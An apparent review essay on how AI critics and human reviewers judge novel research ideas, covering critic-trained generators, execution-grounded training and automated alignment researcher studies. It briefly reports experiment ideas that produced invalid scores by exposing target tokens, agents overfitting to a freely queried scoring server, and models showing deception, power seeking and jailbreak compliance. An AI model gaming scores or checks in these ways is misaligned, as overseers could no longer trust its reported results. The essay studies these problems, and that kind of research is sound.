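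The 60% critic from the earlier calculations shows why both kinds of pair are necessary. Suppose it marks unfamiliar ideas down by one standard deviation of its scores, and the two ideas in each pair differ in true value by two standard deviations. Without the penalty, it would pick the better idea 68% of the time. With the penalty, it picks correctly 89% of the time when the better idea is familiar, but only 39% when it is unfamiliar. On an ordinary benchmark with equal numbers of both kinds, it would score 64% and look like a slightly weaker critic with no particular bias. If the two kinds were scored separately, a few dozen pairs of each would make the 50-point gap obvious.

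The descriptions should leave out results, and they should all follow the same format so that the critic can't identify an unfamiliar idea by its style. Sternlicht and colleagues did both, but found that putting every idea into a common format made the judges even less stable. The developer should also vary the prompt, since a penalty that appears under one wording might disappear under another.

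A benchmark like Wen and colleagues' already records which ideas worked, so a developer could sort its pairs by familiarity without the expense of running new experiments. The benchmark's experiments would have to be more recent than the critic's training data, which might otherwise include their results. Even then, published experiments cover only the unfamiliar ideas that someone thought worth testing. To learn about the others, researchers would have to run experiments on unfamiliar ideas chosen at random, before any critic had filtered them.

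## How well human experts recognize unfamiliar ideas

Trained AI critics usually learn their standards from human verdicts, such as reviewers' scores, citations and journal decisions. A critic that predicted those verdicts perfectly would reproduce their mistakes. Like AI critics, human reviewers are vicarious selectors in Campbell's sense, so they too may undervalue ideas unlike the ones they learned from.

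### Scoring proposals before anyone tries them

The closest human equivalent of an AI critic is a reviewer of grant proposals. *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2016) reports an experiment with an American medical school that had invited ideas for research on hormone-related disease and received 150 short proposals. Boudreau and colleagues recruited 142 of the school's researchers as evaluators and randomly assigned 15 proposals to each. The evaluators rated each proposal's likely impact from 1 to 10, without knowing who had written it or who else was scoring it.

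To measure novelty, a professional librarian labelled the proposals with terms from the standard index of medical research. A proposal counted as more novel if a larger share of its term pairs had never appeared together in about 21 million published articles.

Scores rose with novelty at first, then fell for the most novel fifth of proposals. After adjusting for topic, the author's record and the proposal's format, Boudreau and colleagues estimated that the most novel proposal would score 2.67 points below the least novel. That is about one standard deviation of the scores, the same size as the familiarity penalty in the earlier calculations. Without these adjustments, the gap was only 0.25 points, which could be due to chance. The novel proposals apparently had other features that evaluators liked, which nearly offset the penalty.

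Nobody carried out the proposals to see which would work. Boudreau and colleagues acknowledge that very novel proposals may be worse on average, in which case the low scores were partly deserved.

Evaluators also gave lower scores to proposals close to their own work, with the closest experts scoring a proposal about one point lower than the most distant ones did. Ranking each proposal by its closest expert alone would have moved the average proposal 32 places out of 150, so a critic's training labels depend a lot on whom the developer asks. The novelty penalty was about the same at every distance, so choosing more distant experts probably wouldn't remove it, and neither would adding more evaluators who also penalize novelty.

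### What happens to novel papers

*Bias against Novelty in Science* (Wang, Veugelers and Stephan, 2016) studied how other scientists receive novel work after publication. It counted a paper as novel if it cited a pair of journals that no earlier paper had cited together. According to NBER, the economics institute that published the study, 11% of papers qualified.

In a summary for Social Science Space, Wang and colleagues report that highly novel papers had 40% higher odds of being among the 1% most cited in their field and year, which raises a 1% chance to about 1.4%. Recognition was also slow. In a 2016 LSE blog post, *Bias against novelty in science*, they report that moderately novel papers were significantly more likely to be top cited only when citations were counted over at least nine years. Highly novel papers also appeared in journals whose average article drew 18% fewer citations.

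This is a problem for critics trained on citations, such as the judge Tong and colleagues built. The 2025 papers in their test had less than two years to gather citations, and novel papers are less likely than others to be top cited over such a short period.

Journals can also reject papers that later become highly cited. Siler, Lee and Bero (2015) followed 1,008 papers submitted to three leading medical journals. The journals accepted 62 of them, according to *Physics Today* (2014). Of the 808 that were eventually published, the three journals had rejected the 14 most cited. Editors had rejected 12 of those 14 without sending them to reviewers.

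The result is weaker evidence against the journals than it seems, because they accepted so few papers. A random choice of 62 papers would have included about one of the top 14 on average, and would have missed them all about a third of the time. The journals therefore showed no skill at finding the most-cited papers, but no sign of avoiding them either. Further objections on the blog Statsguy are that citations are a crude measure of groundbreaking research, and that Siler and colleagues had no data on whether the rejected papers were groundbreaking.

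Siler and colleagues concluded that journal editors and reviewers generally made good choices. *The effectiveness of journals as arbiters of scientific impact* reports that rejected papers later received only 40.3% as many citations as the median paper in the journal that finally published them. Like some of the reward models that Gui and colleagues tested, editors and reviewers can judge most candidates well and still judge the very best ones poorly.

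### Why journals may favour novelty when funders don't

In *Is novel research worth doing?*, Teplitskiy, Peng and colleagues (2022) found that journals preferred novel papers. They measured the novelty of submissions to the biology journals *Cell* and *Cell Reports* and to 47 physics journals by how unusual the pairs of journals in each paper's reference list were. The journals accepted the most novel fifth of papers 5.9 percentage points more often than the least novel fifth, compared with an average acceptance rate of 32%.

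Most of this preference for novelty came from editors. Among papers that reviewers liked equally, editors accepted the most novel fifth 7 percentage points more often, and at *Cell* 18.1 points more often. Reviewers were roughly neutral overall, though at the physics journals they were 5.8 points more likely to recommend the most novel fifth than the least novel fifth.

Conventionality helped papers get accepted too. Teplitskiy and colleagues measured a paper's novelty from its most unusual pairs of journals and its conventionality from its median pair, so a paper could score highly on both. The most conventional fifth of papers had an acceptance rate 19.9 points higher than the least conventional fifth. Papers generally did best if they were mostly conventional but included a few unusual combinations.

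These figures may overstate the preference for novelty. Teplitskiy and colleagues could include a rejected paper only if it later appeared elsewhere, which excluded about half of *Cell*'s rejections. If novel papers were less likely than others to appear elsewhere after a rejection, the acceptance rate for novel work would look higher than it was.

The disagreement with Boudreau and colleagues may partly come from what each team measured. Index terms describe what a proposal is about, while a reference list shows which earlier work a paper's authors drew on. A paper with unusual references may still report a routine experiment. Fields and journals also differ. *Cell*, unlike the other journals, accepted conventional papers less often.

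Whether reviewers judge an idea before or after it is tested probably matters most. Teplitskiy and colleagues cite a model by Gross and Bergstrom in which even unbiased reviewers turn down novel proposals and welcome novel results. An idea can change reviewers' minds only if they doubt it at first. Suppose a reviewer gives a surprising idea a 10% chance of being right and a safe one a 60% chance. The safe idea looks much better as a proposal. An experiment then gives a result that is 20 times as likely if the surprising idea is right as if it is wrong, which raises that idea's chance to 69%. The reviewer may now prefer the surprising idea because it taught them something.

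A critic that scores untried ideas is in the same position as a grant reviewer. On balance, the evidence suggests that experts penalize the most unusual ideas before there are results, but not afterwards. Teplitskiy and colleagues say that many studies of funding competitions also found a preference for conservative projects. None of this shows how much of the penalty is a mistake, because few rejected ideas are ever tried.

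### Model ideas against expert ideas

Si, Yang and Hashimoto (*Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, 2024) had reviewers compare ideas from a language model with ideas from people. They gave 49 researchers in natural language processing, the study of how computers handle language, ten days to each write a proposal for a new way of prompting language models. Each proposal addressed one of seven topics, such as safety or factual accuracy. The language model wrote proposals on the same topics.

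The model's proposals came from a generate-and-critique pipeline. Claude 3.5 Sonnet looked up related papers and wrote 4,000 short ideas per topic, of which only about 200 were distinct. The same model then served as the critic, comparing full proposals in pairs over five rounds. For a third set, one of the Stanford researchers picked the best proposals by hand in place of the critic. Another model rewrote every proposal in the same style so that the writing wouldn't reveal where the proposal came from.

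Seventy-nine researchers wrote 298 blind reviews. On a ten-point scale, they gave the experts' ideas an average of 4.84 for novelty, the critic's picks 5.64 and the hand-picked ideas 5.81. The model's lead in novelty held up in all three statistical tests. Overall scores were closer, at 4.68, 4.85 and 5.34 in the same order.

The experts may not have offered their best ideas. Thirty-seven of the 49 thought of their idea during the study, and on average they placed it in the top 43% of their past ideas.

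The reviews are also weak evidence of quality. When Si and colleagues split the reviewers in half, the two halves agreed on which ideas were in the top or bottom quarter only 56.1% of the time (chance is 50%). *TASTE* raters agreed about as little before they talked to each other. On the same measure, reviewers of finished papers at two machine-learning conferences agreed 66.0% and 71.9% of the time. The pipeline's critic had picked accepted conference papers over rejected ones 71.4% of the time, but it matched the reviewers' verdicts on the new ideas only 53.3% of the time.

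### Carrying the ideas out

In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) then had 43 researchers each carry out one idea from the first study. Experts had written 19 of the ideas and the model had written 24. Each researcher received a random idea within a preferred topic, and they spent an average of 103 hours on the work. They could change details of the experiments but not the proposed method. Each wrote a short paper, and 58 reviewers scored the papers without knowing where the ideas had come from.

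| Score out of 10 | Expert ideas, before | Expert ideas, after | Model ideas, before | Model ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

Scores for the model's ideas fell significantly more than scores for the experts' ideas on all four measures. The experts' ideas finished ahead, but with only 43 projects this lead could be due to chance. The results are good evidence that the first reviewers overrated the model's ideas relative to the experts', but much weaker evidence that the model's ideas were worse.

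The first reviewers often assumed that a method would work. One wrote, "Assuming the experiments are successful and thorough, it would be a solid paper". Reviewers who saw results could judge whether it did, and they also noticed missing comparisons and heavy computing requirements. Some of the model's proposals had impressed the first reviewers with plans that were impractical. Six proposals included ratings by people, such as native speakers of several languages, which the researchers replaced with automatic scoring to save time and money. Leaving out those six didn't change the result.

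Scores given before the projects were carried out hardly predicted the scores given afterward. The correlation between overall scores was −0.09 for the model's ideas and 0.16 for the experts' ideas. With so few projects, a true correlation of 0.3 is still possible in both groups, which would make the reviewers about as good as the 60% critic in the earlier calculations. Differences in how well people carried out the projects would also have weakened the correlation.

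The fall in novelty scores is harder to explain, since carrying out an idea doesn't change how original it is. The second group of reviewers spent an average of 53 minutes on each review, compared with 32 for the first, and may have recognized more earlier work.

### Ideas that only look new

Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, asked 13 experts to look for copying instead of rating novelty. The experts read 50 documents written by models: 36 new proposals made with the Stanford team's code, four examples the Stanford team had published, and ten papers from The AI Scientist, an automated research system.

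The experts scored each document from 1, for a completely original method, to 5, for one that matched one or two earlier papers part by part. A score of 4 meant that much of the method came from two or three earlier papers. Gupta and Pruthi then asked the earlier papers' authors to check the high scores. These authors confirmed scores of 4 or 5 for 24% of the documents. The share was 36% when Gupta and Pruthi included cases where they couldn't reach the authors.

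One document that scored 5 was a Stanford example called "Semantic Resonance Uncertainty Quantification". Its method matched a 2023 paper step by step, but it called the paper's weighted adjacency matrix a "resonance graph". The paper's authors confirmed the match, which the Stanford reviewers had missed.

Experts who expect copying may overestimate it. In four cases the earlier authors lowered a score by two points or more, and the final figures include those corrections. More importantly, Gupta and Pruthi didn't give the experts any human proposals, so nobody knows how many of those would have failed the same check.

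Gupta and Pruthi had GPT-4o write disguised copies of known papers, and software did badly at finding the sources. When given a copy and its source together, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o each recognized the copying about 89% of the time. When they had to search for the source themselves, Claude's success rate fell to 51% and GPT-4o's to 69%. The plagiarism checker Turnitin and the academic search system OpenScholar caught none of the 36 copies they received. A critic that judges novelty therefore needs good search more than better judgement about whether two methods match.

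### Which errors a critic would learn

Reviewers can reject good ideas for being unfamiliar or accept ideas that merely look new, and the same reviewers could easily do both. In Boudreau and colleagues' experiment, scores rose with a little novelty and fell with a lot. Reviewers may therefore give a higher score to a known method under a new name and a lower score to an idea that departs from everything they know.

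A critic trained on scores for untried ideas would probably learn both errors, but the evidence is stronger that it would learn to accept ideas that look new. In the first Stanford study, overall scores had a correlation of 0.73 with novelty and only 0.10 with feasibility. A critic trained on those scores would favor ideas that seem novel and give little weight to whether anyone could carry them out.

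Whether a critic favours or undervalues novel work would depend on the labels used to train it. Training on citations from the first few years after publication would lead it to undervalue novel work. Training on journal decisions might lead it to favour novelty, but editors and reviewers made those decisions after seeing results. If the critic applied the same preference to untried proposals, it would reward surprising claims without the evidence that had made them convincing.

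A critic that only follows a prompt may have different faults. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites evidence that language models reviewing papers focus more on technical validity and less on novelty than experts do. This critic might be less likely to overrate old methods that have new names, but it might also undervalue a truly new idea.

Si and colleagues suggest training a critic on the results of ideas that people have carried out, which would avoid some of these problems. But collecting new results takes a lot of work. The 43 projects in the second Stanford study took about 4,400 hours.

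## Training the generator on the verdict

When the critic only filters ideas, a good idea that it wrongly rejects may be proposed again in the next batch, and a better critic can review the rejects. Training the generator on the critic's scores weakens both safeguards, because the generator learns to stop proposing ideas the critic scores low.

### Scientific Thinker

Tong and colleagues, who trained Scientific Judge to predict which of two papers would have more citations, then used it to train a generator called Scientific Thinker. Training repeats four steps:

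1. A program gives the generator the title and abstract of a highly cited "seed" paper and asks for a follow-up idea with high potential impact.
2. The generator writes a group of candidate ideas, each with its own title and abstract.
3. Scientific Judge compares every idea in the group with every other. An idea's reward is the share of its comparisons that it wins.
4. A reinforcement learning algorithm called GRPO makes ideas with above-average rewards more likely and the rest less likely. A penalty discourages the generator from moving too far from the original model.

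A group of four ideas needs six pairwise comparisons. If the ideas win three, two, one and zero comparisons, their rewards are 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0. GRPO subtracts the group's average and divides by its standard deviation, which gives 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. Since each comparison has exactly one winner, the average reward is always 1/2, regardless of the ideas' quality. The generator therefore learns only which of its own ideas the critic ranks higher. If an idea loses every comparison because the critic marks it down for being unusual, training discourages that idea most.

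Tong and colleagues trained the generator on 4,000 seed papers from January to July 2025, with a small version of Scientific Judge as the critic. To test it, they had the generator and a rival model each propose one idea for the same seed paper. GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Gemini 3 Pro then voted on which idea had more potential impact. Each column of the table covers 200 seed papers held out from training.

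| Generator and rival | Wins, January–July seeds | Wins, August–December seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Thinker (30 billion parameters) against its base model | 81.5% | 83.0% |
| Same, but trained with an ordinary model as critic | 73.0% | 70.5% |
| Thinker (4 billion parameters) against its base model | 76.5% | 76.0% |
| Thinker (30 billion) against three strong models, average | 54.2% | 54.2% |
| Its base model against the same three, average | 30.3% | 27.8% |

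Training led the generator to produce ideas that other models judged better, and the effect carried over to later papers. But most of the improvement didn't depend on learning from citations. The generator trained by the ordinary critic, which was the same small model before its citation training, still won more than 70% of the time.

Thinker competed against GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, which were also the judges, so one of the judges had written an idea in each of these contests. Thinker beat the first two and lost to Gemini. More importantly, nobody carried out any of the ideas, as Tong and colleagues acknowledge. The win rates show that a generator trained to produce ideas one critic prefers also produces ideas that three other models prefer. That agreement may not mean the ideas are good, because language models tend to share errors of judgement. In the Stanford experiments, ideas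 that impressed reviewers on paper lost their lead once researchers had tried them. The test also used one idea per seed paper, so the win rate could rise even if the generator's ideas became more alike.

*The Invisible Leash?* by Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), one of the seed papers, argues that reinforcement learning tends to narrow the range of a model's answers. Its abstract ends with a call for methods that shift probability towards neglected solutions. Thinker proposed a bonus for reasoning that departs from the base model's likely paths but still looks promising. This is a sensible follow-up in a direction the seed paper had already suggested.

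### How a preference for the familiar compounds

Training can turn a critic's slight bias toward typical text into a large change in what the generator proposes. Zhang and colleagues derived a formula in which a text's probability after training is proportional to p^(1 + α/β) × e^(quality/β), where p is its original probability, α is the strength of the bias and β is the weight of the penalty for diverging from the original model.

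The exponent comes from balancing the reward against the penalty. If π is a text's probability after training, the reward minus β × log(π/p) is the same for every text at the best solution, because if it were higher for one text than for another, moving a little probability to the first would improve the total. So π is proportional to p × e^(reward/β), and the bias term in the reward, α × log p, contributes the extra factor p^(α/β).

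Suppose a generator can write only three proposals, all equally good. The quality term then cancels, leaving the power of p.

| Proposal | Before training | After, α = β/2 | After, α = β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80% | 89.5% | 94.6% |
| Less common | 19% | 10.4% | 5.3% |
| Rare | 1% | 0.13% | 0.015% |

The rare proposal appears about once in 100 samples before training, and after training about once in 800 with the weaker bias and once in 6,800 with the stronger one. To keep its original odds against a rival that was 100 times as likely, a proposal must be better by α × ln(100), or about 4.6α. That margin doesn't depend on β, so a stronger penalty for leaving the original model reduces the distortion but doesn't change which ideas become less likely relative to their rivals.

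Zhang and colleagues estimated α from human ratings of equally correct answers and got 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another. These values apply to the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole text, so they can't be plugged in directly. On the per-token scale, the bias multiplies a text's odds relative to an equally good rival by e^(−αd/β), where d is how much lower the text's average log-probability is than the rival's. If its tokens are about 10% less likely on average, d is about 0.1. With an α of 0.57, the text's odds then fall by a factor of 1.8 if the developer sets β to 0.1, and by a factor of about 300 if the developer sets it to 0.01.

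The estimates come from ratings of chatbot answers, so α could be larger or smaller for a critic of research ideas. Zhang and colleagues also found that base models usually gave a higher probability to the answer the judges preferred, including in a dataset that GPT-4 had labelled. But that comparison didn't control for quality, so the preferred answers may have been more probable because they were better.

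### Training with a checklist

A developer can try to avoid this bias by having the critic answer specific questions instead of giving an overall impression. *EvoIdeator* (2026), from researchers at Huawei and the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam, describes a generator trained with a nine-item checklist. Five items are primary: whether the idea builds on established work, is feasible, states a specific problem, plans for risks, and has a method that could prove it wrong. The secondary items are innovation, writing, layout and length. A language model marks each item as met or not met, judging them separately so that good writing can't hide a weak method. For each item not met, it quotes the faulty passage and suggests a correction. The generator then revises its proposal, and training rewards both drafts.

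The reward formula is meant to put rigour first. A proposal that meets at least four primary items gets one point for each of them and nothing for secondary items. Otherwise, it gets one point for every item it meets, primary or secondary. Innovation therefore earns nothing once a proposal is nearly sound. Under the formula as printed, fixing a serious fault can also lower the reward. A proposal that meets three primary items and all four secondary ones scores 7, while one that meets all nine scores only 5.

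The trained model has four billion parameters, but after one revision it matched or beat Gemini 3 Flash on every primary item except feasibility. A different language model from the one used in training scored the proposals for 96 research questions. The table shows how often revised proposals met three of the items.

| Model | Established work | Feasibility | Innovation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 94% | 25% | 41% |
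| Trained model | 99% | 31% | 47% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 91% | 54% | 42% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 91% | 53% | 60% |

Training didn't lower the model's innovation score, though the six-point gain could be due to chance. The innovation item covers whether the proposal clearly states what is new and whether it is surprising, so a known method under a new name might pass. No human experts scored the proposals.

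Written comments mattered as much as the reward. A version trained without comments wrote equally good first drafts but couldn't improve them by itself. Revised proposals met an average of 6.0 items when the comments came from DeepSeek-V3.2 and 5.8 when they came from the DeepSeek model used in training, but only 5.1 when they came from Gemini 3 Flash. *EvoIdeator* attributes the gap to style, since the generator had learned to follow comments from one family of models. A DeepSeek model also did the scoring in the main tests, so shared preferences could explain part of the difference. Either way, a developer who trains a generator with one critic may find it harder to switch to a different critic later.

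### When the reward is a real experiment

If biased opinions were the only problem, replacing the critic with a test of how well each idea works should solve it. Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a system that could check this, described in *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*. A language model proposes an idea in ordinary language, another model call turns it into code, and a cluster of processors runs the experiment and returns a score, without any critic reading the proposal.

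Si and colleagues gave the system two problems. In one, it had to find a better way to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model to solve mathematics problems, starting from a GRPO program that reached 48.0% accuracy. In the other, it had to reduce the time needed to train a small language model to a target level of error, starting from 35.9 minutes. They kept the scoring code out of the system's reach because some ideas in early trials had produced invalid scores by letting the model see the tokens it was supposed to predict.

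They first tried evolutionary search, which changes the prompt but not the generator. After an initial batch, variations on ideas that had beaten the starting program made up half of the next batch and a growing share of later ones. For the rest, they showed the generator a random sample of earlier ideas and asked for something completely different. Within ten rounds, the search found a method with 69.4% accuracy on the mathematics task, where the best student in a Stanford course had reached 68.8%. It also cut training time on the speed task to 19.7 minutes, but the human record was 2.1 minutes.

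On the speed task, the search also beat drawing the same number of independent ideas from GPT-5, so the results of earlier experiments improved later proposals. Claude Opus 4.5 kept improving as the search went on, while GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 soon levelled off. The 69.4% method was not a great conceptual advance. Sonnet found that a simpler version of the training algorithm worked better here, then carefully tuned its numerical settings. However, most of the ideas from all three models changed the algorithm rather than just its settings, and several resembled papers published in the previous three months.

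Si and colleagues then used the experimental results to train a generator, Qwen3-30B, by reinforcement learning. Each round tested 256 ideas for the mathematics problem or 128 for the speed problem. The reward was accuracy for the mathematics problem and 1 divided by the model's final error, or loss, for the speed problem. Ideas whose code failed got zero.

The average reward rose from 0.253 to 0.343 on the mathematics problem and from 0.194 to 0.246 on the speed problem, but the best result in each round fluctuated without improving. On the speed problem, the generator increasingly proposed two simple ideas: replacing one standard method of rescaling the network's internal signals with another, and averaging the network's weights over recent training steps. These made up 51 of the 128 ideas at the start and 119 by the end. The generator's reasoning also became shorter. Ideas that followed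 long reasoning were more likely to fail when run, probably because they were more complicated.

The reward encouraged the generator to propose safe ideas. On the speed problem, the starting program had a loss of 3.255, worth a reward of 0.307. The best idea from the evolutionary search had a loss of 3.141, worth 0.318. An idea that good would need to run successfully about 96% of the time to average the same reward as one that only matched the starting program but never failed. On the mathematics problem, the equivalent figure is 69%.

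A pipeline can lose its unusual ideas even without any subjective judgment. Ordinary reinforcement learning maximizes the average reward, which a generator can raise by giving up risky ideas, but research often depends on the best result. The effect was partly due to the reward Si and colleagues used, which gave a good idea that the coding model couldn't implement the same score as a useless one. Rewarding only improvement over the starting program would reduce the penalty for failure relative to the reward for success.

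Si and colleagues tried three remedies: showing the generator earlier results, rewarding longer reasoning and penalizing similar ideas. They saw no clear benefit in the first rounds and stopped early, so these methods could still work over a longer run. The evolutionary search used stronger models, so comparing it with reinforcement learning doesn't show that search would have done better with the same generator.

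### Whether training extends a model's range

Researchers have had a similar argument about mathematics and code, where a program can check each answer and training uses the result as the reward. They measure a model's range by pass@k, the share of problems it solves at least once in k attempts. A pipeline that samples thousands of ideas and tests the best ones depends more on pass@k for a large k than on pass@1, which matters to a user who wants one answer.

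Reinforcement learning strengthens successful answers that the model happens to produce, so an answer it has a one-in-a-billion chance of producing will almost never earn a reward. This is a reason to expect a limit on what the generator can learn. But training on other problems can still raise that answer's probability indirectly, so experiments have to measure how strict the limit is.

Wu and colleagues compared models before and after this training, usually with thousands of attempts per problem. ProRL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model whose developers designed its training to sustain exploration, solved 48 problems that its base model never solved, but failed on 175 that its base model solved. Both solved another 2,388. Larger models changed less. One 14-billion-parameter model solved 16 new problems and no longer solved 23 that its base model could.

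Training on correct answers doesn't have to narrow a model this way. In another test, Wu and colleagues trained two copies of the same model on the same mathematics data, one by imitating example solutions and the other by reinforcement learning. Across six benchmarks with 256 attempts per problem, the model trained by imitation gained 101 problems and lost 50, while the one trained by reinforcement learning gained 48 and lost 112. Longer reinforcement learning can also increase the losses. On one set of olympiad problems, a model had lost 22 after 30 steps and 61 after 300.

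A developer could easily overlook this narrowing. In ProRL, token choices became more random on average, with entropy rising from 0.44 to 0.52. But the entropy of the final answers fell from 1.30 to 0.66, because differently worded responses increasingly reached the same few answers.

The lost problems may overstate the damage, since a model can reach a right answer by luck. On the AIME competition, the base model solved 93.3% of problems within 8,192 attempts and ProRL solved 83.3%. The answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would almost certainly find each one in that many attempts. Wu and colleagues cite work in which this kind of training looks better when the reasoning must also be correct.

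Wu and colleagues attribute some of the problems that ProRL newly solved to better formatting. Others required the model to combine skills that it already had separately, which they take as a sign that nothing fundamentally new appeared. But Thagard's study of discoveries and inventions suggests that in research, a new combination of known parts can be a real discovery.

More recent results are still mixed. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports a test that cost about three dollars. Reinforcement learning raised a 14-billion-parameter model's pass@1 by 2.1 points, but the original model solved more problems within 64 attempts. The test had only 30 problems, so one or two could decide the result, and the claim that such training "does not expand" a model's abilities is too strong. The subtitle of *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026), "Finishing, Reliability, Rarely Reach", expresses a milder version of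 the same view.

By contrast, *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reports gains in both pass@1 and pass@256 for models from three families. The method finds problems at or just beyond the edge of what a model can solve, gives the model a teacher's guidance on them, and uses reinforcement learning to make the new skills reliable. A model's range can therefore grow during training that includes reinforcement learning, but here the new reasoning came from the teacher.

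No teacher can supply an idea that nobody has had. The closest substitute may be a search that tries many unusual ideas and keeps the few that work. The generator could then learn to imitate those ideas. A developer can also save a copy of the generator before training it and keep drawing some ideas from that copy, which may still propose ideas that the trained version no longer does.

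## When experiments decide: automated alignment researchers

When Si and colleagues trained a generator on the results of experiments, it converged on two safe ideas. An alternative is to leave the generator's weights unchanged and have it read each result before deciding what to try next. An automated alignment researcher, or AAR, is an AI agent that proposes, runs and analyses alignment experiments with little human direction. Two studies from Anthropic gave teams of AARs problems where each idea could be scored on how well it worked. The agents still use their own judgement to choose what to try, but each trial takes few resources, so ideas they doubt have a fair chance of being tested.

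### Weak teachers and strong students

People may eventually have to supervise AI systems more capable than they are. Wen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) studied a small version of this problem in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, in which a weak model supervises a stronger one. The main task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people preferred. A model with 0.5 billion parameters labelled the training examples, making many mistakes, and a model with 4 billion had to learn the task without seeing the correct labels.

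The score is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (ceiling − teacher's accuracy),

where the ceiling is the accuracy the student reaches when it trains on correct labels. Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 80%. A student that reaches 75% then has a PGR of 0.75, and one that only matches its teacher has a PGR of 0.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and the best reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 in five days. The agents worked for 800 hours in total and cost about $18,000 in computing and model use. Each had its own workspace, but they posted findings on a shared forum, exchanged code, and sent their predictions to a server that returned the PGR.

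The agents had several advantages in this comparison. The researchers tuned known methods, while the agents had the code for those methods and could also invent new ones. If the two researchers each worked eight hours a day, they spent 112 hours in total, about a seventh of the agents' time. Still, the agents' time cost only $22 an hour, and 0.97 is close to the most any method could achieve.

### An "alien" method

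Wen and colleagues found most of the agents' ideas simple and intuitive, but they called a few "alien". Their example is a method called Overlap Density, which reached a PGR of 0.75. It discards half of the training examples and trains the student on the rest:

1. The program runs every training example through the strong model, before any training, and records the model's internal representation of it as a list of numbers.
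2. It trains a simple classifier to predict the weak teacher's labels from these numbers, always testing it on examples it hasn't seen. An example scores well if the classifier can predict its label.
3. It finds each example's nearest neighbours in the strong model's representation. An example scores well if its neighbours have the same label, and also if they are close by.
4. It checks how sure the weak teacher was. The best score goes to labels about which the teacher was roughly 89% sure, on the theory that greater certainty suggests a shortcut and less suggests noise.
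5. It puts the four scores on a common scale, adds them with weights, and keeps the top half of the examples, balanced between the two labels. The strong model then trains on those examples with the weak teacher's labels.

The method treats a weak label as reliable when it fits the way the strong model already organizes the examples, because a label that doesn't fit is more likely to be wrong.

The idea is less alien than it looked, because *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens* (Shin, Cooper and Sala, 2024) had already introduced a quantity called overlap density for the same problem. Some examples contain both an easy pattern, which a weak model can use, and a hard one, which only a stronger model can learn. The weak teacher labels these examples correctly because of the easy pattern. The student can then learn the hard pattern from them and apply it where the easy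 one is missing. The paper proposed looking for such examples and collecting more data from sources rich in them.

Their method instead sets aside the examples about which the weak model is least confident, then searches the rest for ones that resemble them. The agent's four scores are new in that sense, but the name and the basic plan of choosing data this way were published more than a year earlier. Wen and colleagues don't mention this work, and it isn't clear whether the agent knew of it. Like the reviewers who missed copied methods in the Stanford study, they may have overestimated how new an idea was because they hadn't seen its source.

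### Directions the researchers expected to fail

Wen and colleagues also say that the agents succeeded in many directions that "the authors had expected to fail". If so, a pipeline with these researchers as its critic would have rejected some ideas that worked. This fits the fourth meaning of "cannot recognize", in which only an outcome test shows an idea's worth. But the evidence is anecdotal, because the researchers didn't publish predictions made before the experiments or a list of the directions they had doubted. Readers can't tell how often they were wrong or how confident they had been.

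These ideas were not hard to understand afterwards. Wen and colleagues say they spent far less time understanding and checking the agents' solutions than they would have spent proposing them. The agents' advantage was that they could try an idea without first convincing anyone.

During development, Wen and colleagues compared this approach with something closer to an ordinary generate-and-critique pipeline. Claude wrote a large pool of specific research ideas in advance, and agents working from the pool made much less progress than agents that started with a vague direction and thought of specific ideas as they went. The pool leaned heavily towards a few approaches, such as having a model train on its own predictions. Extra rounds of sampling, checking and debate reduced this problem but didn't remove it. Many ideas also sounded principled but failed, and the agents kept spending computing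 on them when they would otherwise have changed course after early bad results. Wen and colleagues never ran this comparison at full scale, so the result is only suggestive.

The same work also notes that an evolutionary search may abandon a good idea because of a faulty setting if it sees only the final score, while an agent can read the training logs, find the fault and run the experiment again. The agent can therefore rework a weak idea instead of just keeping or discarding it, which is some of what Gabora thought selection left out.

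### How far the weak-to-strong results carry over

The agents could ask the server for a score as often as they liked and keep whatever happened to score well, so a PGR of 0.97 partly reflects luck and fitting to that particular test. Wen and colleagues considered limiting submissions, but found that a limit made a difference only when it was very low, such as ten submissions in hundreds of hours.

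New datasets are a better check. *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), Anthropic's summary of the study, reports that the researchers applied the two best methods to judging solutions in mathematics and code. They could adjust only the methods' numerical settings. The best method reached a PGR of 0.94 in mathematics and 0.47 in code, still twice the human baseline. The second reached 0.75 in mathematics but made the student worse at code. It relied on the strong model's untrained guesses, which were much less accurate for code. Luck on the original test can't explain a PGR of 0.94 on different data, so at least one of the agents' discoveries was real.

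The researchers then tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. It improved the result by 0.5 points, a difference within the range of chance. The summary describes this as the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one with a PGR of 0.78, so they may never have tested the best method at that scale. The method requires the untrained model to have useful preferences between answers, but these were too weak on the production data. Wen and colleagues suspect a better way of eliciting these preferences would help. They also concede that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the models and data used to find them.

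### Ten alignment failures

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave teams of agents a more practical job. Each team had to fix one of ten kinds of bad behaviour in a small open model, such as sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief), deception, power seeking, or compliance with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training).

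Before a team started, four other agents searched the literature and wrote a shared survey of known methods. Then five agents, running on Claude Opus 4.8, worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. In each round, an agent did the following:

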